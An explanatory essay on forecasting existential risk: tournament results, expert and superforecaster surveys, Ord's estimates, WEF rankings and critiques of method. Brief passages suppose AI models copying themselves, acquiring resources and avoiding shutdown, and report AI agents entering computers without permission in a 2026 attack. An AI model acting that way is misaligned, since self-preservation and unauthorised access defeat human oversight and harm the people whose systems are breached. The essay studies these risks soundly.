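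Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't work for human extinction. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% and another at 0.38%. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score them. If it survives, their squared errors will be 0.0009 and 0.000014, which are practically the same. Both forecasts made survival very likely, so it would favour the lower one by a likelihood ratio of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03.

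*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed reciprocal scoring as a substitute for waiting for the outcome. Organisers randomly assign very accurate forecasters to two separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organisers can then score a prediction about 2050 within days. If the teams can't collude, each team's best strategy should be to study the evidence and assume that the other is doing the same.

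Karger and his co-authors report that scores for how well teams predict one another's forecasts closely track accuracy on short-range questions. Nobody knows whether they do so over decades. If every team makes the same mistake, they will all score well despite being wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest forecasting tournament on existential risk, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock run with Josh Rosenberg, organised it. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats.

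Karger described the four stages in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers combined the two groups into mixed teams. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, and they wrote about 5 million words in the process.

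The organisers offered money for persuasive explanations and for accurate short-range forecasts. For dates after 2030, they used a form of reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted the answers of other experts and superforecasters.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

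The table gives the medians by route. The last column covers specialists answering for their own field, except in the bottom row, which covers all the experts.

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
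| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but AI the most likely cause of extinction. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that this is because an AI system could hunt down survivors, whereas a war or a disease would probably miss some remote islands. AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, almost six times the superforecasters' figure.

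The two groups agreed most closely where they had a historical record to start from. According to the institute's post on biological risks, teams forecasting natural pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years usually began with a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. After allowing for vaccines and better medicine, superforecasters ended at about 4% and experts at about 8%.

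The organisers asked about the worst pathogens in separate surveys, without written explanations, because a discussion might have given someone dangerous ideas. Only seven biological specialists answered the final survey, so their estimate of 1.01% is weak evidence of what the profession thinks.

The published risk forecasts have no separate row for climate change or disinformation. Participants forecast temperatures and progress in clean technology, but a climate disaster could count towards the total risk only if it killed people quickly. A quarter of humanity could die at an even rate over fifty years without the deaths reaching the threshold. Permanent disempowerment would also not count if most people survived.

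### How far to trust such small percentages

The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from separate causes add up to less than 0.5%, but their median estimate for extinction from any cause is 1%. Medians don't have to add up exactly, and the forecasters may have been allowing for causes nobody asked about. Even skilled forecasters may also struggle to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.5% chance.

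The institute found a much larger inconsistency when it surveyed the public. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two versions also gave different examples of probabilities, so either the format or the examples could have caused the difference. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, since many experts had already thought carefully about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but nobody had tested it on the participants.

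Participants may also have relied on earlier estimates. The background material on AI listed seven, four of which were exactly 5%.

Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers. The institute's post on AI risk reports that the 16 superforecasters with the best scores put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the five AI specialists with the best scores put it at 0.24%. If people who predict others' answers well also forecast risks accurately, the risk is lower than either group as a whole believed. However, the scores may not reflect accuracy, because the superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

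### Why debate changed few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially shift either side's views. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. In May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute contacted a few of them again, and most kept their forecasts. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did react, raising their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% in about a year.

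Practical problems are part of the explanation. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype. Another participant spent about 90 minutes on one initial forecast and often waited more than a week for comments, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

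More time would probably not have produced agreement, though. For a follow-up published in 2024, the institute brought together 22 people who were either concerned about AI risk or sceptical of it. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the project and, in Karger's view, came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates barely converged.

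The researchers had hoped to find events before 2030 that would settle the argument. They asked both groups how much various developments would change their estimates, but even the most informative question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

One such development was a finding by an independent evaluator, such as METR, that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance of happening by 2030 and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so

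0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x,

which makes x about 0.09%. If the finding never came, the sceptics would hardly change their minds, and they were almost certain it would not come. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed AI agents entering computers without permission, but that is only part of the ability in question.

The groups agreed that AI would become very powerful. The sceptics put the chance of AI outperforming people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Very bad outcomes included extinction, as well as the death of half of humanity combined with a large fall in well-being.

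Much of the disagreement is therefore about when AI will become dangerous, but the tournament's final survey suggests that the arrival date of advanced AI explains only a small part of it. When respondents assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

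Karger thinks the remaining gap comes from broader beliefs about how fragile the world is and how well governments respond to danger. This fits the tournament's finding that people who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war.

### The first forecasts to come due

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (apparently counting each deadline separately). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

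| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are not independent. They are still evidence against the suspicion that AI was mostly hype.

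Experts forecast climate technology less accurately than superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to use medians for the long-range questions too.

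The institute had hoped to use forecasters' short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range fears to believe. It found almost no relationship between how well people had predicted 2024 and how worried they were about 2100.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were close to the results on four of five benchmarks and about 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a cybersecurity test.

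### The surveys of 2026

*Introducing LEAP* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To meet the definition, an AI must outperform professionals in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives by 2100, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

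In the 2022 tournament, experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. Compared with LEAP's dates, these suggest that the two groups now disagree much less about timing. They don't show that experts have become more cautious, because the definitions differ. Neither survey's dates are forecasts of harm, so LEAP's timelines do not replace the 2022 figures for catastrophe.

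LEAP's survey results have also proved easy to misread. One question asked people to predict how a future panel would describe AI's progress, but the institute at first presented the answers as direct probabilities. The two can differ widely, since someone who is sure that progress will be slow may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it fast. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the error.

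The fifth set of results, published in February 2026, included superforecasters' predictions of when AI would match them at forecasting, and it led to another complaint. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more "bullish" than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how soon AI is expected to match them, but its complaint is still a reason to check such summaries against the full reports.

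### Three lists that measure different things

The most quoted estimates for individual pathways come from one person, Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6 overall, with 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He warned that the true values could easily be three times higher or lower.

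For nuclear war, Ord's estimate of 0.1% is close to the superforecasters' 0.074%. His estimate for AI is 26 times theirs, and his estimate for engineered pathogens is over 300 times theirs. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Ord's estimates include existential catastrophes short of extinction. That could explain much of the difference on AI, which might take control without killing everyone, but it seems less likely to explain a 300-fold difference on pathogens.

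In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A separate group was asked only about this outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so the wording evidently affected the answers.

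The same survey produced an even larger difference on timing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the same chance that by 2116 every occupation would become fully automatable. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI professionals for a 2025 paper and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Someone can be an expert in building AI without having considered the main arguments about takeover.

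The World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, publishes a very different list. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 experts and leaders rated how severe a set of named risks would be over two years and over ten. Conflict over trade and investment ranked first over two years, followed by misinformation and disinformation, which had led the two-year ranking in the 2024 and 2025 editions. Extreme weather ranked first over ten years.

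| Source | Outcome | Period | Climate | Disinformation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 0.1% | Not listed | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | To 2100 | No separate figure | No separate figure | 2.13% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date in the main question | Not asked | Not asked | 5% |
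| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Severe harm to much of the world's economy, people or resources | 2 years | Extreme weather is 4th | 2nd | 30th |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | The same | 10 years | Extreme weather is 1st | 4th | 5th |

These lists don't necessarily contradict each other. A respondent in Davos could consider disinformation the most serious problem of the next two years and still give it no chance of killing a tenth of humanity. A harm will rank high in severity if nearly everyone expects it, but a 2% chance of a global disaster may rank low.

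The two lists also differ because they categorise risks differently. The Forum splits environmental danger into extreme weather, biodiversity loss, changes to Earth systems and pollution, so the environment can take several places near the top. Ord lists final causes, which mostly excludes anything that mainly makes another disaster worse. He discusses such "risk factors" separately, with war between great powers as his main example. Disinformation fits better among these risk factors than on a list of things that could end humanity by themselves.

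### How researchers judge the methods

In a 2020 paper, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed ten ways of estimating the probability of existential hazards, including one person's judgement, surveys, prediction markets, diagrams of the failures that would have to occur, and simulations. They compared the methods on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, cost and usefulness to policymakers, and found no single best one. Their main complaint was that researchers keep quoting poorly made estimates when better ones are available.

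In his reply the same year, the risk researcher Seth Baum observed that the easiest methods generally produce the worst results. Writing down a personal estimate takes minutes, while a careful model of nuclear war may take years. By that standard, the tournament improves on Ord's table, because many people answered precisely defined questions and had to defend their answers. Carlsmith's six-premise estimate is also easier to criticise than a single number, because readers can identify which premise they reject.

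Baum also stressed that the chance of an existential catastrophe depends on how severe an event is. The tournament's medians give a rough idea of how likely superforecasters thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. Dividing their extinction figure by their catastrophe figure gives about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear war and 0.7% for pathogens. They apparently thought that a catastrophe caused by AI was about ten times as likely to end in extinction as one caused by nuclear war. A researcher studying collapse would also need a figure for catastrophes that leave survivors without working institutions, but the tournament had no question about these.

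### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar past events or established theory to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the published figures are guesses, and that expressing them as percentages makes them look more scientific than they are. A forecaster's good record on elections doesn't help much, because it cannot show whether they overestimate the probability of very rare events.

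Karger replies that officials cannot avoid forecasts, because even a government that does nothing about AI has assumed that the risk is too small to matter. Stating the estimated risk as a number lets other people challenge it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that long-range accuracy may quickly fall to chance, but think forecasts one to five years ahead could still help governments act in time.

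Both positions are partly right, and a simple calculation shows where each applies. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and that a safety measure would reduce its probability by a tenth. If the measure costs C and the probability is p, it is worthwhile when

p × 0.1 × $100 trillion > C.

A $10 billion measure is worthwhile if p is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI specialists' 12% are both well above that, so a government need not decide which group to believe. A $1 trillion measure is worthwhile only if p is above 10%. The two estimates then support opposite decisions, and neither is reliable enough to justify the choice. Baum similarly says that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability.

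The tournament's participants also agreed more about how to allocate resources than about how large the risks were. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. The one exception was in the final survey, when the superforecasters gave more to nuclear war than to AI in dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these dangers.

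### Who does this research

For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched an academic database for documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. They found 3,437 and grouped them by how many references they shared. The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Most of the research comes from the United States and Britain. Men heavily outnumber women among its authors, and a small group wrote many of the articles.

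AI is the largest topic, followed closely by climate change. Nuclear war and disinformation do not form groups of their own, even though researchers have studied nuclear war for decades. This partly reflects the search terms, since someone can spend a career on nuclear strategy without using the phrase "existential risk". The counts measure what researchers in this field pay attention to and are not evidence of which danger is greatest.

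The same concentration affects surveys. The tournament recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat. The survey results don't show whether people joined because they had studied the evidence and found it alarming, or found it alarming because they had joined.

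Shared reading and shared friends also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average answer is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. For 30 experts and an invented correlation of 0.5, this is about two. Adding another 300 from the same circle would hardly help, while a few well-informed people from other countries and disciplines could help a lot.
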